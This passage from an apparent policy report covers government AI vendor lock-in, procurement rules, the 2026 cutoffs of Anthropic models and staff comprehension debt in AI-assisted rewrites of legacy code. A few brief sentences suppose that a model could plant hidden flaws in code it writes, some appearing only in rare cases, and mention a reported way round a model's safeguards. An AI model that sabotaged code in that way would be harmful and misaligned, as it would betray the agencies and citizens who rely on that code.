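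Nearly three-quarters of the executives in the IBM survey said they would pay 20 percent more to keep several AI vendors. For an agency that spends $5 million a year on models, that would be an extra $1 million a year. Over ten years, the extra spending would pay for itself through lower premiums only if it cut the switching cost by at least $7.7 million, which is probably more than the whole cost of changing model supplier. Keeping a second supplier approved and using it occasionally would be cheaper. Protection against suddenly losing a supplier may justify spending more.

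### Did Alberta swap an integrator for a model supplier?

Alberta dropped a procurement with upfront costs of $19 million and gave the work to its own staff, who used AI models from three companies. Those staff, rather than an AI company, took on the integrator's job of understanding the system and deciding how to change it.

The province's position is strongest on PRISM, its property and construction software. Suppose changing model supplier took that team three months of work, a pessimistic guess for a team that already uses several models. At the team's stated cost of $118,000 a month, the switching cost S would be $354,000. That would let a supplier charge a premium of about $46,000 a year over ten years, or about 3 percent of the team's cost. An integrator holding a $54 million contract could have charged a far larger premium.

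Alberta has tied itself more closely to one supplier in its larger programme of scanning and rebuilding old applications. Hemmadi reports that its new AI applications run on Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic, the agents that review applications for security and quality are built on its own software kit, the Claude Agent SDK, and check each application against roughly 95 controls on every pass. Moving those agents to another supplier would mean rebuilding the layer that runs them and confirming that the new versions catch the same faults. The code for the province's tools is public, so a competitor can estimate that work before bidding. Few customers of integrators could offer this.

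Alberta's cloud platform deserves as much attention as its models. Glubish writes that the PRISM team processes documents on Google's enterprise platform, using Gemini and Google-hosted copies of Claude. If the team switched from Claude to Gemini, its contract for the models would change, but Google would still be its host. Glubish told Hemmadi that Canadian governments are "very dependent" on AI infrastructure located in or controlled from the United States, and he promises to buy Canadian computing capacity.

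So far, Alberta's new dependence is smaller than the one it replaced. But the province relies heavily on its own small team and might need an integrator again if several people left.

### The one-dollar deals

In 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, began a programme called OneGov that offered agencies AI assistants at introductory prices of $1 for ChatGPT or Claude, 47 cents for Gemini and 42 cents for xAI's Grok. These deals cover assistants for office staff, not payment systems. They matter for core software because an agency that starts rewriting that software will find it easiest to use a model that its lawyers, security officials and staff already know.

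The first deals ran out in autumn 2026. Will (2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*) reported OpenAI's new terms in September, and Wilkinson (2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*) reported Anthropic's in October. Both companies now bill by the token, a small unit of text. Will (2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*) reported in November that Google had kept its old price.

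| Supplier | Introductory price per agency | Terms since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | Half off token use; no platform fee or minimum spending; to the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40 percent off token use; no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 | Same price, extended twice, to 28 February 2027 |

Nobody has published what agencies will pay in total under the new terms. GSA credits OneGov's AI tools with $1.4 billion in savings for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. If GSA measured those savings against list prices, the same use at half price would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The bill will also be hard to predict. Wilkinson cites the research firms Gartner and Forrester, which warn that customers can't easily see how vendors count tokens and that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost.

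A price increase from a nominal $1 is not by itself evidence of lock-in. A locked-in customer pays more than a new customer would for the same thing, and federal agencies are paying 40 to 50 percent less than the list price. Google's extension at 47 cents suggests that suppliers are still competing for these customers. The prices agencies pay once the discounts end, in OpenAI's case after 2028, will better show whether they are locked in.

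In April 2026, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica applied the findings of its earlier Microsoft investigation to the new AI deals. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to the government and offered agencies a free security upgrade. Once an agency had installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly, so it had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees when the free period ended. A former Microsoft salesperson called the plan "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft said its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration.

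The parallel with AI is imperfect because several companies sell general-purpose assistants that do much the same work, and an agency can try a second one without removing the first. ProPublica reports nothing new about what the AI renewals cost.

In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the cheap deals may not have tied agencies to one product technically, but they already have through habit, because most people stay with whatever they have. If she had to destroy her own Claude account, she said, "I would weep". She also believes agencies have lost bargaining power. Federal purchasing rules warn against "buying in", in which a seller bids below cost and expects to recover the money later.

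For example, in October 2026 the health department planned to give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition, on the ground that only Claude could meet its needs, as Alder (2026) reported in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. The department needed chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis and administrative controls, which other companies' assistants also provide. But it had defined its requirement as keeping its existing Claude service, which only Anthropic could do. Tillipman read the department's notice of the planned award as an admission of dependence.

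Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, studied when agencies in the mainframe era bought without competition. The value of the purchase, the number of rival vendors and an agency's long experience with its current supplier all influenced the choice.

The same department shows that switching is possible. Its Food and Drug Administration began moving a staff chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the White House told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department also said it would later hold an open competition and choose several suppliers. Judging by the notice, the department seems to be avoiding an inconvenience more than it is held back by a large S. By the formula, though, a supplier can still overcharge an agency that is unwilling to go through the inconvenience of switching.

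GSA also runs its own service, USAi, which gives agencies models from several companies in one place and lets them switch models without negotiating a new contract. The free access was an introductory offer too, and agencies now have to pay, according to Will (2026) in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

### Rules on buying AI

Contract terms can lower S, but an agency has to negotiate them before it depends on the supplier. Agencies often accept free offers without negotiating exit terms. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, which draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts, describes agencies getting AI through free pilots, grants and features added to software they already have.

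In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22 on how agencies buy AI. Agencies must protect themselves against lock-in with terms on portable data and models, knowledge transfer from the vendor, and clear pricing. They must also stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memo covers solicitations issued from October 2025 onwards.

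The memo has a large gap on AI rewrites because it is mainly about buying AI systems. An integrator that wins a contract for a new benefits program and chooses to write it with a model is selling software, so the memo only advises agencies to consider requiring disclosure. An agency could therefore receive a million lines of machine-written Java without knowing which model wrote them or having any claim to the prompts.

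GSA has drafted a contract clause for AI purchases. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the revised version in August 2026. One of their complaints was that it might exclude open-source AI. If it does, it would reduce portability, because an agency can run an open model on its own machines or move it to another host.

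### Data rights and the SHARE IT Act

Data rights are the contract terms that set out who may use, copy, change and share software made for a government. Under the usual US federal terms, the government gets unlimited rights in code that a contractor first produces under the contract, so it may change the code, publish it or give it to a competing supplier. These rights don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code.

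An agency with unlimited rights in the software it paid for may still struggle to change supplier, for two reasons. The contractor can keep tight control of software it developed with its own money, which may include the translation tool, a library of prompts or a runtime that the new program needs. If the program can't run without that runtime, unlimited rights in everything else are of little use. A right to use something also doesn't oblige the contractor to deliver it, so the contract has to list each item the agency wants, including the tests, the recorded outputs of the old program, the rulebook that guided the translation and the scripts that build the program.

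The SHARE IT Act, which became law in December 2024, requires agencies to obtain enough rights for the whole federal government to use and modify custom code, and to keep that code in a repository that other agencies' staff can reach. An agency that follows the law therefore has a copy of its code that is outside the integrator's control and that a new supplier can read as soon as it starts work.

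The act doesn't apply to commercial software, national-security systems or code written only as an experiment. An integrator can therefore escape much of it by selling its product as a commercial package with some configuration. The act covers code but not the prompts and agent set-ups that make up much of the cost of leaving a model supplier.

### Who owns code that a machine wrote

US copyright law protects only human authorship, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-generated picture. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompting a model does not normally make someone the author of its output. People can still own the parts they write, arrange or substantially change. If a model writes most of a program and engineers correct some of it, much of the code may have no copyright owner.

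A lack of copyright mostly helps agencies, because the contractor can't use copyright to stop an agency from giving the code to a competitor. The contractor can still refuse to hand over code that the contract didn't require it to deliver, or use a licence to bind the agency to secrecy. A clause that assigns "all copyright" to the government transfers nothing where no copyright exists, so an agency is safer with clauses that require delivery and forbid restrictions on use.

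A close translation of a program is legally a version of the original, so if a contractor owns the copyright in the old COBOL code, it probably has a claim on the new Java code too. Code written by federal employees has no copyright in the United States, but contractors have worked on many systems over decades, under terms that nobody can now find. An agency should settle who owns the old code before it pays anyone to translate it. A model might also reproduce part of somebody else's protected program, so the contract should say who pays if the owner sues.

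In Britain, by contrast, a 1988 law gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. In an AI rewrite, that could be the agency that ordered the work or the integrator that ran the model. The government has consulted on abolishing the rule, but while it stands, a British contract should name the copyright owner.

### Exit plans

An exit plan sets out how a supplier will hand over a system, including the files, the passwords, the help its staff will give and the price of that help. The supplier usually writes the plan at the start of the contract but carries it out at the end, when it has little reason left to cooperate.

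The EU's Data Act addresses part of this problem for cloud services. Providers must help customers move their data and other digital assets to a competitor, and from January 2027 they can't charge for the switch. Customers still have to replace any services the new provider doesn't sell, and their staff have to learn the new system.

AI makes it much cheaper to find out whether an exit plan works. Once a year an agency could give its repository to a second supplier's model, ask for a real change, such as a new tax rate, and run the tests on the result. If the attempt fails, the agency learns which file, permission or piece of knowledge is missing while the first supplier is still under contract. The hours and money spent on the attempt also give the agency an estimate of S for the next price negotiation.

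## What happens when an AI supplier is withdrawn

Exit plans are written for an agency that chooses when to leave. In 2026 the US government twice cut off a leading AI supplier, leaving customers hours or days to react. The switching-cost formula doesn't cover this case, because it describes a customer who can take its time. After a sudden cutoff, the agency loses whatever work it can't do until a replacement is running, so even an inexpensive switch can do a lot of harm if it takes three months.

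### The government's break with Anthropic

The first cut-off resulted from a contract negotiation. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Less than two hours later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest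 account of these events.

The department issued the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government-wide ban and one designation. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. MeriTalk explained at the time that the rulings left Claude barred from Pentagon work but available to other agencies.

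The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had no evidence of a real risk. On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

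The White House had meanwhile softened its position, and by late April it was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In September the commerce secretary described Anthropic and Trump as "in tune", while a senior Pentagon official insisted that the designation stood (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

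The ban therefore applied to civilian agencies for only 27 days. An agency that spent March rebuilding its tools around another model could have waited, but it could not have known that.

### What agencies and contractors had to replace

Several agencies shut off Claude the same day. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) describe what some of them had used it for.

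| Agency | Use of Claude | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Moved them to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and tested xAI's Grok |
| State | Internal chatbot, StateChat | Switched it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days |
| Health and Human Services | Staff assistant | Disabled it and told divisions to look for alternatives |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting and summaries, on trial | Stopped, and expected no effect on its work |
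| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | Reviewed its options within the six-month limit |

The Treasury case is the closest to rewriting old software. A Treasury spokesman said the engineers had moved "easily", but the head of his department had just announced the ban. The State Department also moved fast, but to a worse model, whose training data ended 13 months earlier than Claude's. One person who knew the system told FedScoop that the order showed the department had been right to build StateChat on several models.

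None of these tools paid a benefit or collected a tax, so they were easy to replace. Military contractors had a harder time. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, but the designation applied to contractors immediately. Microsoft (2026) told the California court that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the military and would have to start re-engineering them at once. In a later brief, Industry Trade Associations (2026) reported that the department wanted some contractors to start complying within days or weeks. Replacing Claude would take some of them at least six months, and many had found no good substitute for Claude in parts of their work.

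These companies were supporting Anthropic's case and had reason to stress the cost. But the Pentagon's move took even longer, between seven and eight months. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September officials expected to finish moving classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The department removed Claude more than a month after its own deadline and did not explain the delay (Qué!, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026).

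A department that starts looking for a replacement only when it loses an AI supplier may wait a long time, and security approval is one likely reason. Vetting Anthropic for classified work took 18 months.

### Claude inside other companies' products

Cancelling a contract with Anthropic doesn't necessarily remove Claude from government systems. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, point out that Claude is built into Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running AI models. Federal agencies use all three. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed possible cyberattacks with a tool from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon.

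Agencies don't always know what they depend on. FedScoop checked 20 agencies' published lists of AI uses for 2025 and found Claude or Anthropic in about half. Treasury's list didn't mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were coding with it.

These layers can also make a supplier easier to replace. Bedrock offers models from many companies, so a customer can change the model and keep the rest of its set-up. StateChat runs on Palantir's software, and the State Department replaced the chatbot's model in days.

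Goodwin and Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, which wants a stronger civil service, conclude that a single private company can now destabilize some of the government's most critical functions. The events of 2026 only partly support this conclusion, because the government cut off the supply both times. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin also found that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a copy of Claude already installed in military systems. However, Anthropic can shut down the models it runs on its own service within hours, as it did in June.

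### Three weeks without the strongest models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to turn both off for every customer to be sure of complying.

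The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. Alberta and California use Claude for much the same purpose.

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 through its own platforms on 1 July, after 19 days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Its other models kept working throughout, including Opus 4.8, the next strongest (Fortune, 2026), so most customers could carry on with a somewhat weaker model from the same company. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* warned that programs with a withdrawn model's name written into them could fail until someone changed the name.

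No government payment or records system is publicly reported to have failed during those weeks, but that is weak reassurance because none is known to have relied on either model.

The order is more worrying for governments outside the United States. Alberta's public servants are foreign nationals under American law. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have reopened the models to Americans and kept Alberta out. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider checking their users' nationality. If they do, the next order could cut off only foreign users. A second American supplier would not protect Alberta if Washington applied the same rule to both.

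### An agency halfway through a rewrite

A hypothetical agency that pays unemployment benefits is moving 40 COBOL programs to Java using one company's AI models. Eighteen of the new programs are in production, four are running in parallel with the COBOL versions, and AI agents are translating three more. The other 15 are untouched. The mainframe costs $2 million a month and has to stay on until the last program moves.

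Suppose the supplier's strongest models become unavailable for three weeks. On the first morning, the 18 Java programs pay claims as usual, and so do the COBOL programs that the agency still relies on. The parallel runs continue too, because they compare two ordinary programs. But the three translations stop, and so does the agent that sorts the mismatches from the parallel runs.

The agency's most urgent problem is losing the AI agent that watched the overnight processing and restarted anything that failed. The programs themselves don't call an AI model, and nobody had listed the agent as a dependency. Until someone takes over, a job that fails at 2 am won't be restarted before morning, and some claimants will get their money late.

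The team can switch its agents to an older model from the same company, probably within a day or two. That model makes more mistakes, so tests fail more often and repairs take longer. Even the full 19-day delay would cost about $1.3 million in extra mainframe time, and a delay of a few days is more likely.

A permanent loss is much worse because there is no older model to fall back on. The agency would still have everything in its own repository, including the code, tests, rulebook and recorded outputs of the old programs, but it may lose any prompts and agent set-ups that it kept only on the supplier's service. If a second supplier is already approved and connected, the team might be working again in two weeks, at a cost of about $1 million in mainframe time. If the agency has to find and approve one from scratch, three months would be quick, and a delay of that length would cost $6 million.

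The worst time to lose the supplier is halfway through the project. If the legislature changes the benefit rate in the second month, the staff have to make the change in both Java and COBOL. They can't easily go back to the old system either. If they have updated only the Java versions of the 18 finished programs since those went live, the COBOL versions no longer follow the law. An agency could avoid this by keeping the old versions current until the project ends, but it would then pay for every legal change twice.

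### Whether a ban can reach code already written

A complete ban on Claude would also have to cover the software it has already helped to write. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software firms, told the California court that this was impossible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes plain text, as a human programmer does. A contractor's product may draw on more than 800 open-source packages, and the contractor can't know whether the people who maintain them used Claude. The association argued that once software has shipped, no tool can find the code that Claude wrote, let alone remove it. The trade associations and Goodwin and Salem make the same point.

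The claim is right about finished software that an agency gets from outside. It is less true of the agency's own projects, where a contract can require a record of which code a model wrote. Claude Code can also record its contributions in a project's change history, though developers can turn this off.

It was never clear that the government wanted to remove code Anthropic's model had already written, and the security case for doing so is weak. In the memo behind the designation, the Pentagon worried that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic can't disable or alter a Java program the model wrote last year. A hostile model could have planted a flaw while writing the program, but an agency needs testing and review to catch flaws in anyone's code.

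A government can ban further use of Claude, though the Pentagon found this slow to carry out, but it cannot practically ban everything Claude has already written.

### When a model version retires

Suppliers also withdraw models routinely, but with notice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. NASA's list of AI uses for 2025 listed Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the model for both of its chatbots. Anthropic retired that model from its own service in October 2025, so NASA would soon have needed another one even without the ban.

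A rewrite that takes three years will probably outlast most of the models it starts with. The replacements are usually better, but prompts tuned to one model may work less well on the next. A team can translate a few finished programs again with the new model, run the existing tests and adjust the rulebook before continuing. If the team later regenerates older files, the new code will differ from the old and need the full tests again.

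An agency that installs a copy of the model in its own systems avoids unexpected changes, but it still has to test any replacement. According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic can't update a model that is already in military systems. It has to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

Misner (2026) argues in *Your AI Vendor Could Disappear Tomorrow. Is Your Team Ready?* that teams get so used to how one model behaves that they can't easily work with another. He suggests that they rehearse losing a tool and write down the goal of each task without referring to a particular model. His point applies more to office work than to code, which has tests. A planned model retirement is a good time to rehearse, because the team has to change models anyway.

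### Keeping a fallback

The best-tested fallback is a second supplier that staff already use. This worked at Treasury and the State Department, and the Pentagon now offers its staff several suppliers. On 31 August, it added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal AI service that already had Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

In the imagined agency, having a second supplier ready saves about $5 million if the first one disappears for good. If the chance of that is 10 percent a year, the protection is worth up to $500,000 a year. Approving a second model and giving it a real task every few months should cost much less. Nobody knows the probability, but a single company had two cut-offs in four months.

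A second supplier helps less when the same problem can affect both. Alberta reaches Gemini and some of its Claude models through Google, so a problem with Google could cut off access to all of them at once. Anthropic also argued that the standard behind the June order would, if applied evenly, stop every leading company from releasing new models.

An open-weight model protects against more of these risks. Its developer publishes the trained model, so an agency can download it and run it on its own machines, and the developer can't take it back. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. That may be good enough for a fallback, since DeepSeek's model matched the leading models on Vals AI's test of small COBOL programs.

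Politics is the bigger obstacle, because a department that removed an American company's model for fear the company might tamper with it is unlikely to install a Chinese one. An agency could run the Chinese model on machines with no outside connection and test the code it writes like any other code, but the tests might miss a flaw planted to appear only in rare cases. Mistral and other Western companies also publish open-weight models, which are generally weaker than the Chinese ones but easier to get approved. An agency can rent the hardware when it needs it, so the ongoing cost is mostly the staff time to install the model, get it approved and try it out once or twice a year.

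Agencies could also negotiate for a frozen copy of the supplier's own model. Since Anthropic can't shut down the copies of Claude in military systems, the Pentagon could keep using them while it looked for replacements. A contract could similarly let a civilian agency run its copy for a year after the supplier leaves or a dispute begins. A frozen copy wouldn't help if the government itself banned the model.

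Only staff who can work without AI would get an agency through every kind of loss, including a ban on all the models at once. Judging by the IRS's tax engine, the imagined agency's programmers could not finish its rewrite by hand in any reasonable time. But they could change a benefit rate, fix an urgent fault and restart a failed job at night, which is enough to keep the payments going. To do that, they would have to understand programs they didn't write.

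## Staff understanding of the system

The third premise of the dependence argument is that AI rewrites reduce staff's understanding of the systems they run. Much of what staff once knew about the old systems is already gone, so a rewrite could either restore some of that knowledge or eliminate what remains.

### What staff need to know

An agency understands a system in-house if its own employees can explain what the system does, predict how it will treat a new case and change it correctly. They may use tools, including AI, but must be able to tell whether the tools' answers are right.

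Staff need to know the code, the legal rules it carries out and the reasons for past decisions. Suppose a program for unemployment benefits ignores the first $50 of a claimant's weekly earnings and counts wages in the week the person did the work, not the week the employer paid. A programmer can find both rules in the code, and a lawyer can find the $50 rule in the statute. But the statute doesn't specify which week counts, and the agency chose the week of work because it lost a court case in 1994. If nobody remembers the case, a programmer may simplify the rule and expose the agency to the same kind of lawsuit again.

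AI can help staff understand the code and the law more than the reasons for decisions. Models read code well, and the law is public, but models can find the reason for a decision only if somebody wrote it down.

### Naur's argument that a program lives in its builders

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic argument that documents can't carry this knowledge. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, reasons roughly as follows:

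1. The world changes, so people will have to modify any program that stays in use.
2. To modify a program well, a programmer must see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
3. Nobody can reduce this sense of resemblance to written rules, any more than the ability to recognise a face or a tune.
4. The knowledge behind good modifications therefore exists only in people, and newcomers acquire it by working alongside those who have it.

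Naur calls this knowledge a theory, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can explain what each part represents in the world, why it is written that way, and where a new requirement would fit.

Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from the documentation alone.

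His main evidence comes from a compiler that one group had written and another wanted to extend. The second group had the full program text and ample documentation and was strongly motivated, yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple alternatives that worked within the existing design. Ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the extended compiler without the first group's advice, the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

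This is good evidence that documents tend to leave out something important, though it is only one of two cases Naur describes. His claim that revival is impossible depends on the third premise, which AI has weakened. Models recognise faces and tunes although nobody has written the rules down, and they modify unfamiliar programs every day. A model reading the compiler today would probably identify the facilities the second group missed. It would still lack information about the world around the program that nobody had given it.

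Naur's advice on dead programs also favours rewriting. He thought a new team should discard the old text and solve the problem afresh, because fitting a theory to someone else's code is slow and frustrating. That is a reason to replace COBOL programs whose programmers have retired. But the advice assumes that the people who build the new program will also maintain it. If a contractor's model writes the program and no employee works on it, the program is already dead in Naur's terms when it is delivered.

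### Comprehension debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria in Canada, applied Naur's idea to AI in two 2026 blog posts. She uses "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of understanding of its software, by analogy with "technical debt", an established term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. A team can have readable code and still not know what it is meant to do or how to change it. By the seventh or eighth week of a course, one of her student teams could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

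The software engineer Addy Osmani calls the same problem comprehension debt, and attributes it to the speed at which AI writes code (*Comprehension Debt*, 2026). Code review used to spread knowledge through a team because reviewers had to read their colleagues' work. They could keep up because senior engineers read code faster than junior ones wrote it. A junior engineer with AI can now produce code faster than a senior one can check it, so reviewers approve code they haven't fully understood. Managers see nothing wrong because the tests pass and output is up.

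Osmani doesn't expect better tests or specifications to solve this. People don't write tests for behaviour they haven't thought of, and a specification detailed enough to settle every question would effectively be the program written in another language.

These are essays by experienced people, and the student team might have been just as lost in code it had written by hand. Some readers told Storey that she was describing ordinary bad engineering, which clear specifications and careful review prevent. In her follow-up, Storey agreed in principle but replied that AI makes adding code so easy that even disciplined teams have to slow down deliberately for their understanding to keep up.

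How much this slows the work depends on how much code people need to read. If a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 18 weeks to read the 146,000 lines of tax logic that the IRS converted, and 150 people would need a year to read Social Security's 60 million lines of COBOL. No agency will have its staff read everything, but any agency can have several people read the code that decides how much money someone gets. Those are the right lines to choose because, as *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out, a single critical component that nobody understands can create a large debt. The paper adds that heavy use of AI need not create much debt if people explain, test and maintain what they accept.

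### Experiments on individual programmers

The most careful experiment comes from Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want the result it got. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers, 48 of whom had been coding for at least four years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. All the developers could search the web and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

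According to Osmani's summary, developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and learned from fixing them. The AI group was not significantly faster.

They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

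| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

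Two developers let the model write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86 percent. Their approach is relevant to an AI rewrite, where a model will write the code anyway. But only two people did this, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious than the others.

The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and no participant needed the library for a job. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered only when asked. Current agents complete whole tasks on their own, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when working with them.

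Maintaining a legacy system is more like the task in *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. The students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without. On questions about the code they scored 48 percent with Copilot and 52 percent without, a difference too small to be meaningful in a group of 15. Because they already knew the application when they used Copilot, their second score should, if anything, have been higher.

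Copilot did no measurable harm to the students' understanding of the program. But they produced much more working code without understanding the program any better, which is how comprehension debt grows. After writing some of the code, the eight students who understood the program best went back to look at the code nearly five times as often as the seven who understood it least. Better programmers may have checked more, so this doesn't prove that checking improves understanding.

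For a longer period there are student diaries. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden, who built an app in teams over eight weeks. He found four habits that build up the debt:

- accepting code without knowing why it works
- asking about fragments that the model sees out of context
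- leaning on the model so much that one stops working things out
- lacking the knowledge to notice when the model is wrong

Some students reduced the debt through a fifth habit, asking for explanations or rewriting the model's code themselves before using it. One student's diary described code that worked well until it needed changes, when the student had "a really hard time" understanding even the simplest syntax. Ahmad had no comparison group without AI and doesn't report how common each habit was.

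Other results are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a supervised trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The review also reports trials with 1,222 people in which AI lowered later unaided performance by 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 34th percentile. The gains were mostly among people who asked for explanations, and the losses were mostly among people who asked for solutions.

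Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* compares 275 students who worked with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave only hints, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither understood concepts or code better afterwards, so giving hints instead of answers was not enough to improve learning.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an observational study, has the largest sample. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement, but this was not the case among users on the rosters of two elite competitions that ban AI. People who expect a test without AI may use AI differently while they practise.

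### From individuals to an institution

These studies cover people learning a library or a small program over hours or weeks, while an agency has to maintain a system for decades.

Most of these studies tested people without AI. An agency's staff will usually have a model at hand, so weak unaided skills do little harm day to day. They matter when the supplier is gone or when the model makes a mistake that someone has to notice. Staff would need to debug in both situations, and debugging was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

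The participants also chose how to use the assistant, whereas an agency can set rules for its use. The studies are therefore best read as a forecast of what happens if managers set no rules and staff under a deadline fall back on their habits.

Finally, an institution needs only enough people to understand each program, not its whole staff. We can very roughly treat the two quiz averages as the chance that any one employee understands a particular program, and assume that these chances are independent.

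| Staff on the program | Chance that nobody understands it, at 67% each | At 50% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 2 | 11% | 25% |

If five people work on a program, careless use of AI raises the risk that none of them understands it from 0.4 percent to 3 percent. Cutting the team to two raises the risk to 11 percent, even if nobody uses AI. These figures aren't predictions, because they assume that each person's understanding is independent, and real employees talk to one another and share blind spots. They do suggest that losing staff can harm an agency's understanding more than the gap measured by the quiz scores does.

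### What the IRS lost

FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump* reports that the Treasury's inspector general counted 2,497 IT employees, or 29 percent, who left the IRS between January 2025 and January 2026. The agency moved another 1,143, or 13 percent, to its chief operating officer's staff against their will, for duties such as overseeing support functions. Government Executive reported a 31 percent shortfall in April 2026, which is close to the 29 percent who left, not counting those who were moved.

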